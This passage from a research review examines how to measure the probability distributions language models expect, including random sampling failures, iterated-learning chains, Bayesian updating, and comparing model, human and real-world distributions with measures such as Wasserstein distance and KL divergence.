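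Abaskohi and colleagues found a less consistent pattern in three small models. The base version was clearly better in one, Llama-3.2-1B, where it passed 11% of the tasks and the post-trained version passed about 3%. They describe a modest gain from post-training, but the scores they report elsewhere for this post-trained model are lower than the base model's. Base models also gave more impossible values, so their wider spread was partly error. None of the base models in these comparisons sampled reliably. Using a base model avoids the worst of the narrowing, but its spread still needs checking.

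### The effect of wording

The order of the options can change the answer. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, in that order, and the models favoured "up". When the list began with "up" and "down", they favoured "left" and "right". Someone who used only the first prompt might have concluded that the models preferred upward movement.

Varying the wording can also recover some of the missing spread. In the survey experiment, the researchers randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and where the personal details appeared in the prompt, then pooled the answers. The mean distance from the real results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect, so a test of robustness to wording has to change more than the formatting.

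Two results suggest that the improvement was more than added noise, which would bring narrow answers closer to almost any broad distribution. The differences between imaginary Democrats and Republicans matched the real differences more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. In Qwen3-8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the model's own description fell from 0.51 to 0.29, and the answers ended up closer to that description than to an even spread.

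### Newer models

Newer models fail in different ways. In the same test with integers from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in every call and Gemini 3 Flash gave 42 in 91% of calls. GPT-5.4 did much better, with its most common answer, 73, making up only 11% of the total. It gave 59 different integers, compared with about 87 for a perfect sampler. When sampling from stated distributions, it was still off by 0.13 to 0.50, though its lists matched them exactly.

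Abaskohi and colleagues tested a wider range of distributions. Their benchmark has 448 tasks, including named distributions, short programs with random output and everyday situations. A model passes a task if a statistical test cannot distinguish 100 of its answers from 10,000 true draws. The test is lenient, and a random number generator passes every time. Nemotron 3 Super passed 32.6% of the tasks, GPT-4o 23.9%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4.7%. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o here, although it is much better at random integers. One popular test is therefore not enough to infer how well a model samples in general.

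Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model that Gu and colleagues tested, had to choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, it chose one of the servers about 0.1% of the time. These papers don't test any models from the second half of 2026, and the uneven results so far are a reason to test each new model before relying on its answers.

Access to tools is another problem because a model that can run code may call Python's random number generator. The spread of its answers then comes from a program. Gu and colleagues found that some runs returned the same "random" values, probably because the software environment started the generator from a fixed point. Tools should be off when the aim is to measure the model's own distribution.

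### What a narrow set of answers shows

When a model answers 42 to most requests for a random number, it is choosing a number, not predicting that a lottery ball will show 42. Any permitted number is an acceptable answer to such a request. The same applies to "Give the height of a random man", so a model's answers may not match what it would predict about the next thousand men.

Some experiments show directly that models can use a distribution they fail to sample from. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt and asked for a draw from a given distribution. Qwen3 models with eight billion parameters or more correctly worked out which value corresponded to that number, for both an even spread and a bell curve, so they had lacked a source of randomness.

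A model's reasoning text can also contain a wider range of numbers than its final answers. Qwen3.5-35B tended to repeat one number as its final answer. When Abaskohi and colleagues instead collected the numbers mentioned in its reasoning, samples of 20 passed 47% of the tasks, against 17% for the final answers. With Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek V3.2, however, the numbers in the reasoning matched the targets much less closely than the final answers, so this isn't a general way to recover a model's expectation.

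A model with a broad expectation can give a narrow set of answers, but so can a model whose expectation is narrow or mistaken. It is reasonable to infer a narrow expectation from narrow answers only if the same model, asked in the same format, can reproduce a broad distribution when the prompt states one.

### What an accurate description shows

Descriptions raise the opposite worry. The heights of American men appear in many published tables, and a model could reproduce "average 175 cm, standard deviation 7 cm" without those figures affecting anything else it writes. Pew also publishes its survey results, so some of GPT-4o's accuracy may come from memorized percentages.

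The survey experiment gives mixed evidence about this. Across the 100 questions, the error of the descriptions had almost no correlation with the error of the simulated answers (0.008), so how well the model describes opinion on a question doesn't help predict how well its simulated people will answer it. But pooled answers moved towards the description when the wording varied, which suggests that the two draw partly on the same information.

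Small models may describe distributions poorly, too. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly identified the type and parameters of nearly every distribution in five of the six families that Arabi and colleagues tested. But the probabilities it wrote out for new kinds of distribution had a median distance of 0.71 from the target, which was as poor as its samples. Naming a bell curve and its standard deviation is therefore weaker evidence that a model can describe a distribution than saying how many men fall into each band.

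A better test of use is to change the population and see whether the model's description and its ordinary writing change together. American men are on average 13.9 cm taller than American women. If a model describes that difference correctly, its token probabilities for the heights of characters in a story or patients in a medical note should also shift by roughly that amount when "he" becomes "she". Both sets of probabilities will have some reporting bias, but any bias that is the same for men and women will cancel out. If only the description shifts, the model is more likely to be reciting the difference than using it.

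### Training models to sample better

Researchers have also tried to train models to sample more accurately. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on requests for random numbers from 24 kinds of distribution. On 12 other kinds, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. Across four rewordings of the request, the trained models did better with their worst wording than the original models did with their best. After training, some models were worse at arithmetic.

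Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer that depends on how many of the other answers in its group match it. If q(x) is the target probability of an answer x, and p̂(x) is its frequency among the other answers, the reward is 2(q(x) − p̂(x)). The reward is therefore negative for an answer that comes up too often and positive for one that comes up too rarely. On kinds of distribution not included in the training, the excess distance fell from 0.589 to 0.376. *MaD-RL* (2026) also trains models to match chosen frequencies, and reports some loss of accuracy on the tasks themselves.

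Arabi and colleagues trained a model on prompts that stated the distribution of opinions in a country or of coloured balls in an urn. They then removed the stated probabilities from the test prompts, so the model had to infer them from the country or the contents of the urn. Training still reduced the excess distance by 56% to 69%. The model may have had the information before training but lacked a way to express it. But it could also have learned something about each country from the real survey percentages in the training prompts. Because training changes the model, its answers afterwards are only indirect evidence of what the original model expected.

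### Checking whether the readings agree

A researcher can combine the methods as follows:

1. Fix the population, the unit and the bins, and write about ten prompts that contain the same information. Vary the phrasing, the order of the options and the place of the details.
2. Test each method on a known distribution in the same format. For example, tell the model what percentage of slips in a bag carry each height, and ask for one slip. If 200 calls all give the same height, don't use repeated answers to measure spread.
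3. Take every available reading with every prompt. Turn tools off, keep the temperature at 1, record invalid answers and correct for sampling noise.
4. Calculate the total variation distance between prompts within each method, and then between methods. A gap between methods means little if rewording the question produces gaps of the same size.
5. Change the population, for instance from men to women, and compare how far each reading moves.
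6. Repeat the measurements on the base version if its developers have released it, with a few worked examples in the prompt so that it follows the format.

The pattern of agreement then determines what one can claim:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| All readings agree across wordings and move together when the population changes | Good evidence of a stable expectation |
| Token probabilities and repeated answers differ | Probably a fault in the measurement, such as missing wordings, a changed temperature or reasoning before the answer |
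| Answers are narrow, but the description and the base model are both broad | Post-training has probably narrowed the answers, so their width is not the model's expectation |
| Only the description is broad and accurate | It may be recited, so report it as the model's description and leave the expectation open |
| The readings change greatly with the wording | No single expectation to report, only a range of readings |

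Agreement may also hold for one feature of the distribution but not another. The heights of the people in coats, for example, had about the right average but far too little spread. A researcher can still use such a result to compare the model's average with people's, but would need another reading to compare how much variation each expects.

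## Measuring what people expect, and asking a model in the same way

A researcher with access to a model's weights can read the probability it gives to each possible height. Psychologists can't read people's expectations directly, so they infer them from answers, which depend on how they ask the question. A fair comparison requires asking the model the same question, even when researchers could read its probabilities directly.

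### Direct questions and predictions

To learn what people expect, psychologists often give them part of the information about a case and ask them to predict the rest. The prediction depends on the person's prior, which is the distribution they expect before seeing any evidence about the case. Psychologists use this method because direct questions have drawbacks. Asking someone for the average height of men, for example, doesn't show how much they expect heights to vary. Asking what percentage of men are taller than 180 cm takes that variation into account, but few people think about heights in percentages, and someone who has seen a published table may recite it.

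In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would take in total if it had taken 10 million dollars so far, or how long a cake would bake in total if it had been in the oven for 35 minutes. Each student answered one question on each of five subjects.

Write t for the amount so far and T for the total. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a prior with evidence, gives

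P(T | t) ∝ P(t | T) × P(T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(T) is the prior. P(t | T) is the chance of coming across the case at point t if the total is T. If every moment is equally likely, this is 1/T for any t up to T and zero beyond it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the median of the result as the best prediction, so the true total is equally likely to be higher or lower. The best prediction then follows a different rule for each shape of prior:

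| Shape of the prior | Examples | Best prediction of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Life spans, film running times | Close to the average at first, then slightly more than the amount so far |
| Power law (many small values, a few enormous ones) | Film takings, lengths of poems | The amount so far times a constant, about 1.5 for films |
| Erlang (a peak at low values and a long tail) | Pharaohs' reigns, terms in the US House of Representatives | The amount so far plus a constant |

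The rules differ enough that a few predictions can show which kind of prior someone is using. Multiplying the current figure by 1.5 is sensible for a film's takings, but for lifespans it would predict that a 10-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old man will live to 112.

The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the best predictions for life spans, running times, takings, poems and terms in the House. They were also close for cakes, whose baking times have an irregular distribution. Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated the best predictions from real data, without adjusting anything to fit the students' answers. They had to drop a question about the length of marriages because 52% of the students answered that the marriage would last forever.

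The students did worse on pharaohs. An Erlang prior is proportional to T × exp(−T/β), where β sets the scale. Multiplying by 1/T cancels the first factor and leaves an exponential decline above t, with a median of t + 0.69β. For real reigns β is about 9.34, so the best prediction adds 6.5 years to t. The students' predictions followed the same kind of rule but added too many years. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then asked 35 other undergraduates directly how long a pharaoh typically reigned. Their median answer was 30 years, nearly twice the true median, which corresponds to a β of 17.9. With that β, the best prediction adds 12.4 years, which closely matched the first group's predictions. The direct question and the prediction task revealed the same mistaken expectation, which is better evidence than either alone.

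Height has no running total, so it needs another kind of clue. A researcher could tell people that a witness estimated a man's height at 190 cm, and that such estimates have a standard error of 5 cm. Someone whose prior is a bell curve around 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm should then answer about 185 cm, because the best estimate moves 49/(49 + 25), or 66%, of the way from the average to the witness's figure. With a standard deviation of 12 cm, the answer should be about 188 cm. A few questions like this, which a model can also answer, could show whether people expect heights to vary as much as the random draws that volunteers called out.

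### A crowd can know more than its members

Each student answered only once about each subject, so the results show accuracy only for the group. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) argued that averaging many people's predictions could produce that accuracy even if each person knew very little.

In their alternative, a person remembers only a couple of cases, ignores any that are shorter than the present case already is, and answers with the smallest one left. Someone who remembers men who died at 40 and 80 will answer 80 when asked how long a man of 50 will live. If no remembered case is long enough, the person adds a fixed percentage to the amount so far. With two memories per person, this model reproduced the group's predictions. If it were right, a researcher who compared a language model with the group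 would be comparing it with a distribution that no individual has.

Deciding between the two accounts requires many answers from the same person. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) collected such answers in *The Wisdom of Individuals* using iterated learning, a method psychologists have used to estimate priors in several fields. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) mentions visual memory and musical rhythm among these fields.

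### How iterated learning works

Iterated learning started as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. As a way of measuring a prior, it goes like this:

1. Tell someone a man's current age, such as 39, and ask how old he will be when he dies.
2. Treat the answer as the man's true life span, and have a computer pick an age at random from that life.
3. Ask the same question about a man of the new age.
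4. Repeat this many times, discard the early answers, and collect the later ones.

Each guess generates the data for the next. The starting age gradually loses its influence, and the guesses come to follow the prior, provided the person draws each answer at random from the distribution that Bayes' rule gives.

To see why, suppose that men live either 40 or 80 years, and that someone's prior gives these life spans probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If the last guess was 40, the new age is between 0 and 40, which fits either life span. An age in that range has a density of 1/40 per year if the life span is 40 years and 1/80 if it is 80. Multiplying by the priors gives weights of 0.2/40 = 0.005 for the shorter life span and 0.8/80 = 0.010 for the longer one, so the next guess is 80 with probability 2/3.

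If the last guess was 80, the new age is above 40 half the time, and then the next guess must be 80 again. The other half of the time, the weights are the same as before and the next guess is 40 with probability 1/3. The chance of moving from 80 to 40 is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

Suppose the chain spends 0.2 of its time at 40 and 0.8 at 80, the same shares as in the prior. Moves from 40 to 80 then make up 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.133 of all steps, and moves back make up 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.133. Because the two flows are equal, the shares stay the same. The chain also approaches these shares quickly. If it starts at 40, the chance of finding it at 40 is 0.333 after one step, 0.222 after two and 0.204 after three.

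Lewandowsky and colleagues gave each of 35 people a chain of 20 questions on each of eight subjects, with the subjects mixed together. People didn't end up repeating a single number, as nearly all of them should have if they relied on two fixed memories. Over the last ten questions on film takings, for example, 34 of the 35 people made higher predictions when the film had taken more so far.

The chains stopped depending on their starting values within four questions, and the later answers resembled the real distributions. After allowing for the particular questions people saw, the squared correlation between the quantiles of the answers and those predicted by Bayes' rule ranged from 0.79 for running times to 0.99 for takings and reigns. This measure can overstate the agreement, because two distributions with the same shape but different widths can reach 0.99, and people's distributions for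 takings and reigns did differ from the real ones in spread. The two-memory model fitted slightly better than Bayes' rule for poems and life spans, but worse for the other four subjects that Lewandowsky and colleagues analysed.

The result is good evidence that individuals know more than a case or two, but their knowledge need not take the form of a curve. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that someone who remembers many cases and recalls a different few each time would produce the same answers.

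### The same chains on GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, appear to have been the first to put these chains of questions to a large language model. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps on GPT-4 at temperature 1, with a fresh prompt at each step. They specify in the 2025 version of the paper that the model was the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo and that the prompts told it to give only a single value.

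They used the six everyday quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues had analysed: life spans, film takings, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns, running times and baking times. GPT-4's most common values matched people's for all six. The whole distributions sometimes differed, most of all for reigns, where GPT-4's predictions were closer to the historical facts than people's. The chains for life spans settled after two steps, but those for takings settled only after eleven. That left hardly any steps in which to check that the chains for takings had stopped moving.

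The causal task was about a protein that might switch on a gene. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments were active without the protein and how many of another 16 were active with it. It then predicted how many of 100 fragments would be active without the protein, and how many of 100 inactive ones the protein would switch on. These answers gave a strength for the background causes, w₀, and one for the protein, w₁. If the two act independently, a fragment exposed to the protein is active with probability

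1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

A program used this formula to draw the counts for the next step. In a variant, the protein could switch the gene off. In both cases, the final distributions looked like those from an experiment with people. People tend to expect the candidate cause to be strong, and they have no firm view about the background.

Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the priors they had recovered could predict new causal judgments by GPT-4. When the protein could activate the gene, predictions made by applying Bayes' rule to the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with the new judgments, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein could switch the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The recovered priors therefore contain some information about how GPT-4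 judges new cases, but not much more than a uniform prior does.

For the coin task, GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The program then simulated ten flips of a coin with that share of heads. Most chains ended close to no heads or all heads. The human chains that Zhu and Griffiths used for comparison had behaved similarly, although people in those chains estimated how often each of two words named an object instead of predicting coin flips.

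Zhu and Griffiths made all their comparisons between people and GPT-4 by eye, because they had the human results only as published plots. Comparing plots by eye is enough to see that both distributions of life spans peak in the same place, but not to tell whether they are equally wide, or whether the gap between GPT-4 and people is larger than the gap between two groups of people.

### When a chain settles on something else

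It would be odd if GPT-4 really expected most coins to land the same way every time. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show how a chain can give this result without any such belief. Suppose a model always repeats the share it has just seen, so that it predicts 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10. The next 10 simulated flips might give 2 heads or 4, and the share will keep changing until a set of flips gives 0 or 10 heads, and then stay fixed. On average the share doesn't change from one step to the next, so the chance of ending at all heads equals the starting share. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal numbers of chains at each value, half would end at each extreme, whatever the model expects of coins.

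To address this, Cui and Yu vary the starting value and check whether the final distribution changes with it. They tried this on six models from 2024. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting value and closely followed the pattern expected of a model that repeats the observed share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around one half from every starting value. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting no heads, so all heads was the only value where it could get stuck. Cui and Yu didn't rerun the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths had used, so its coin result could have either explanation. The human result could also have either explanation.

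For life spans, all six models settled on similar distributions from every starting age. This is reassuring about the centre of the distribution but not about its width. Suppose someone has the prior from the small case but always gives the more probable life span instead of drawing one at random. For any age up to 40, that answer is 80. The chain moves to 80 after one step from any starting point and stays there. It passes the test but suggests a prior of 1 for a long life, when the true figure is 0.8.

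With realistic life spans the error is harder to spot, because the answers vary with the randomly drawn ages. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe American men's life spans as a bell curve around 75 with a standard deviation of 16 years. A learner with this prior who always gave the median prediction would never answer below about 71, although a quarter of the men in the distribution die before 64. The chain would have a plausible centre and some spread, but no short lives. This is a serious risk for any chain run on a chatbot, since post-trained models tend to repeat one answer. A simple check is to ask about the same age a hundred times. If the model nearly always gives the same number, the spread in the chain comes mostly from the ages the program drew.

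For such a model, the older prediction task is the safer choice. Researchers can ask about a range of fixed ages and compare the curve of the model's answers with people's. Bell-curve, power-law and Erlang priors produce different curves even if the model gives its best guess every time, so the comparison doesn't depend on random answers.

Even for people, the chain alone can't establish that they draw at random. Lewandowsky and colleagues infer this because the results match the real distributions, and they acknowledge that a different prior combined with a different way of answering could produce the same data. For instance, a person whose prior is too narrow might answer noisily enough to give the right spread.

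The chain also relies on the learner assuming that ages are chosen the way the program chooses them. In the small case, the learner assumed that we meet a man at a random moment in his life. But Zhu and Griffiths asked about "a random 20-year-old man", and every man who lives to 40 or to 80 is 20 for exactly one year. Someone who reasons this way has no reason to favour the shorter life, and will answer 80 with probability 0.8 for any age up to 40. The chain then spends 11% of its time at 40 rather than 20%. In general, it settles on the prior multiplied by the length of the life. For the realistic bell curve, this raises the average by about three years, which hardly matters. The equivalent assumption about film takings could cause an enormous error, because a few films earn so much more than the rest.

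### Are language models Bayesian enough?

Iterated learning also assumes that a model combines the information in its prompt with a prior according to Bayes' rule. Using information in a prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives some support for the assumption, reporting that models trained on mixtures of tasks behaved like ideal Bayesian learners in three settings.

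General-purpose language models follow the rule less well. A Bayesian can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction, so the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later must equal the one she holds now. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues (2024) found language models violating this condition on several simple tasks. Changing the order of examples can also change a model's predictions, even when the order carries no information. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model may still come close on average. How close it needs to be will depend on the quantity being predicted, and I would want to see the gap measured for heights or life spans before trusting the tails of a chain.

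Reasoning makes models much better at updating their beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct result on problems that have an exact solution, and with code they closely approximated it on harder ones. But these problems supplied the prior. A model that can apply a stated prior correctly may still not apply its own when someone asks for a quick guess. And a model that reasons at length about life spans may recall a table of death rates and calculate from that.

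A chain can converge even when no single distribution is consistent with all the model's answers. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, studied related chains, in which a model repeatedly redraws one feature of an object given all the others, such as a cat's coat given its breed and age. If the model gives every value some probability at each step, the chain settles on a unique distribution. When the model's answers contradict one another, that distribution is a compromise between them, but it can still be useful. When Choi and colleagues asked the base version of a small Llama model for random numbers, the chains came closer to the requested distribution than separate requests did. In the post-trained version, the bias in single answers carried over into the chains.

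Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, avoid the assumption that the model itself is Bayesian. They read the token probabilities for a fixed set of answers and take the logarithm of each answer's probability relative to a reference answer. For every prompt they then assume

observed log ratio = constant preference + evidence in the prompt + noise

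Converting the constant preference back into probabilities gives the prior. If the prompts contain no evidence, the estimate is close to a plain average of the log ratios. Cheng and colleagues tested this by asking small Gemma and Llama models how far each letter in a coded message had been shifted along the alphabet. The messages were random letters, so no answer was better than any other, yet each model had its own uneven preferences among the 26 possible shifts. They treat the result as a summary of the model's behaviour, not as something stored inside it.

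For height, a researcher could average over prompts that differ only in irrelevant details. Prompts about goalkeepers or jockeys would be harder to use, because the researcher would first have to know how much evidence about height each word provides. People have no token probabilities, so the researcher would still need another task to measure what they expect.

### What people and models expect things to cost

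A direct question avoids most of these assumptions. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, compared expectations about the price of an electric kettle, a watch and a laptop. They kept their prompts close to the questions in a 2014 study of people by Kao and colleagues. Each question named a price and asked, on a scale from 0 to 1, how probable it was that someone would buy the item at that price. Three models answered each question ten times. Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the ratings and rescaled them to add up to 1 for each item.

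The models' answers agreed with the human figures, with calculated correlations, rather than a comparison of plots, of 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.93 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.92 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the test used only ten prices: 50, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 dollars, and each of those plus one dollar. A model needs only a rough idea of what things cost to rate a 50-dollar kettle as far more likely than a 10,000-dollar one. The test included no prices between 51 and 500 dollars, so it can't show whether the models and people agree about the range in which most kettles are sold. The human answers were also about a decade older than the models, and laptop prices may have changed in that time.

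The same paper shows that a model may state a human-like expectation and then fail to use it. If a friend says that a kettle cost 10,000 dollars, people assume an exaggeration, because they know roughly what kettles cost. The AI models tended to take the number literally, and their interpretations correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. Tsvilodub and colleagues put the AI models' own price expectations, and their ratings of which prices count as expensive, into a mathematical model of how listeners interpret exaggeration. The mathematical model's interpretations correlated with people's at above 0.9, so the AI models' expectations were good enough to support the human interpretation.

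### Whose expectations count as human

"What people expect" usually means what a particular group of volunteers expected. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked undergraduates. The 35 people in the chains came from two university communities, one in Western Australia and one in Louisiana. Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4 with those 35 people, pooled across both countries.

The evidence on differences between countries is thin, but Lewandowsky and colleagues clearly expected some. They left out the question about the House of Representatives because Australians were unlikely to know the answer. They asked about marriages but didn't analyse the answers, because marriages last different lengths of time in the two countries. Annotators in India and the United States also disagreed about the price ranges collected from the web, described earlier. This evidence shows that a model could match one country's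 answers and miss another's, and that removing the questions on which countries differ makes the human standard look more uniform than it is. It doesn't show how much expectations about height or life span vary around the world.

People within one country differ too. The students' predictions about pharaohs varied much more from person to person than their other predictions, probably because few knew much about pharaohs. Pooling such answers mixes how much each person expects reigns to vary with how much people disagree about the typical reign. Suppose each person expects men's heights to have a standard deviation of 6 cm, but people's ideas of the average height differ with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The pooled distribution has a standard deviation of √(36 + 16), or about 7.2 cm. This would look like an accurate expectation of how much British men's heights vary, even though each person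 expects too little variation.

Disagreement also undermines chains that pass from one person to the next, because the proof that a chain settles on the prior assumes that everyone has the same prior. In the example of the two life spans, half the people might give the 40-year life a prior of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. If a randomly chosen person answers at each step, the chain spends 44% of its time at 40, which is neither group's prior nor their average of 50%. Lewandowsky and colleagues avoided this problem by running each chain within one person. A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt avoids it too, but changing the wording between steps could bring it back.

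A researcher who wants a human standard for height should therefore choose whom to ask as carefully as which men to ask about. Asking American adults about American men is one reasonable choice. Each person should answer several questions, so that the researcher can separate the spread in one person's expectations from disagreement between people. The model should get the same questions. It also helps to ask the model how American adults would answer, because a model may estimate the length of pharaohs' reigns accurately and also predict that most people overestimate it. The researcher can then compare both the model's own estimates and its predictions of people's answers with the human data.

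## Comparing the model with people and with the facts

British men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, but the volunteers who called out random heights gave answers with a standard deviation of about 12 cm. A model whose answers varied as much as the volunteers' would match them but be wrong about British men. A researcher therefore has to compare the model's distribution with the survey to see whether it is accurate, and with the volunteers' answers to see whether it resembles what people expect.

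### What the patterns of agreement suggest

| Which distributions agree | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The model has learned the facts, or has learned what people think | Try a quantity that people get wrong, such as pharaohs' reigns |
| The model's and people's | They share a mistake, which the model may have picked up from text | See whether the base model makes it too |
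| The model's and the actual one | The model has better information than the people asked, or is reciting a published figure | Change the population and see whether the model's answers move |
| People's and the actual one | The model has made an error of its own, or the method misread it | Read the model's expectation in another way |
| None | People and the model may err in the same direction by different amounts | Compare the direction of the errors as well as their size |

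A model that makes the same mistake as people can easily appear to perform well. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10, and compared the predictions with people's recorded choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff, but at only 0.61 with what people chose. People's own choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule.

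In another task, people and models saw which set of objects someone had picked and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Liu, Geng and colleagues conclude that the models share people's mistaken expectation that others act rationally. But this conclusion combines results from two different tasks. The researchers didn't ask people to predict other people's gambles, so one of the three distributions is missing for gambles.

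The models they tested were also post-trained. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists their result among several that cast doubt on how well such models reproduce human behaviour. Testing a base model would show whether the mistake comes from the pretraining text or from post-training.

With political opinions, all three distributions can differ. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, used ten questions from a long-running American election survey. Respondents place themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, on issues such as government health insurance. They also say where they think each party stands, and six models answered that question too. Write R and D for the average positions of Republicans and Democrats, with R the higher. The predicted Republican position is then

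predicted R = R + γ(R − D)

where γ measures how far the prediction exaggerates the real gap. If R is 4.5 and D is 3.5, a γ of 0.44 puts Republicans at 4.94 and a γ of 0.89 puts them at 5.39. The average γ was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Every model exaggerated more than people did, although γ varied so much that ten questions aren't enough to rank the models.

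Comparing people with models is more reliable than comparing either with the facts, because people and models answered the same question. Both placed the party, whereas R and D come from voters who placed themselves. A party's politicians may hold stronger views than its voters, so some of the apparent exaggeration could be correct.

A model may also be able to predict a human misperception without sharing it. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), models predicted how willing people think others are to support climate action. Their accuracy depended on whether the prompt included the actual willingness that surveys found. When the prompt includes that figure, the task tests whether a model can predict how far perceptions depart from it, but no longer whether the model can estimate the figure itself.

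### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Total variation distance and KL divergence, introduced earlier, compare the probabilities of particular values. Two other measures use the cumulative distribution, F(x), which is the probability of a value of x or less. For two cumulative distributions F and G,

Wasserstein distance = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)|

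The Wasserstein distance (strictly, Wasserstein-1) is the area between the two curves. It is also the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it has the same unit as the quantity. If a model expects everyone to be 3 cm taller than they are, the distance is 3 cm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves and ranges from 0 to 1.

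Suppose that everyone in some population is 170 cm tall. One model expects everyone to be 171 cm tall and another expects 190 cm. For both models, the total variation distance from the truth and the KS statistic are 1, and the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is 1 cm for the first model and 20 cm for the second, so it is the only one of these four measures that shows how much better the first model is.

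The Wasserstein distance has the opposite weakness with rare events, because it can be small even when someone rules them out. Suppose heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Someone expects the same curve, except that they think nobody can be taller than 190 cm, so they move all the probability above 190 cm to exactly 190 cm. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is less than a millimetre, and both total variation and the KS statistic are only 0.018. But the KL divergence from the truth to this person's expectation is infinite, because they give zero probability to heights that some people have.

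The choice of measure therefore depends on which errors matter:

- Total variation suits categories with no order, such as coat colours. For heights it requires bins, and the result depends on their width.
- Wasserstein distance suits ordered quantities when a large error is worse than a small one. For film takings, a few enormous values can dominate it, so it is better to take logarithms first.
- The KS statistic suits continuous quantities when one wants a standard significance test without choosing bins. It is weak in the tails, where both curves are close to 0 or 1.
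- KL divergence suits questions about surprise and rare events, provided the full probabilities are available. With a few hundred sampled answers, a single empty bin can make it infinite.

Wasserstein distance also works for answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) follows Santurkar and colleagues (2023) in dividing the distance by N − 1, where N is the number of options, and subtracting the result from 1 to get the model's score. A model can score high on this measure without matching people's answers closely. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options and a model always picks the middle one, the distance is 1.2 and the model scores 0.70.

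### The people in coats

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with descriptions of people in coats shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In the prompt, they asked for one person's sex, ethnicity, height and coat colour. They gave the bell curve for height and added that about 68% of heights should fall between 159 and 179 cm and about 95% between 149 and 189 cm.

The table compares the models with the widest and the narrowest spread. Zhao and colleagues measured the KS statistics. The chances, Wasserstein distances and KL divergences are calculated as if each model's heights followed a bell curve. KL divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

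| | Target | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (cm) | 169.0 | 171.3 | 172.5 |
| Standard deviation (cm) | 10.0 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of 190 cm or more | 1.8% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| Wasserstein distance from target (cm) | 0 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| KL divergence, model to target (nats) | 0 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| KL divergence, target to model (nats) | 0 | 0.60 | 66 |
| Measured KS statistic | – | 0.37 | 0.61 |

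The means are only 2 to 4 cm too high, but the tails differ greatly. In 1,000 descriptions, the target implies about 18 people of 190 cm or taller, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the widest distribution of the six models, implies 0.4.

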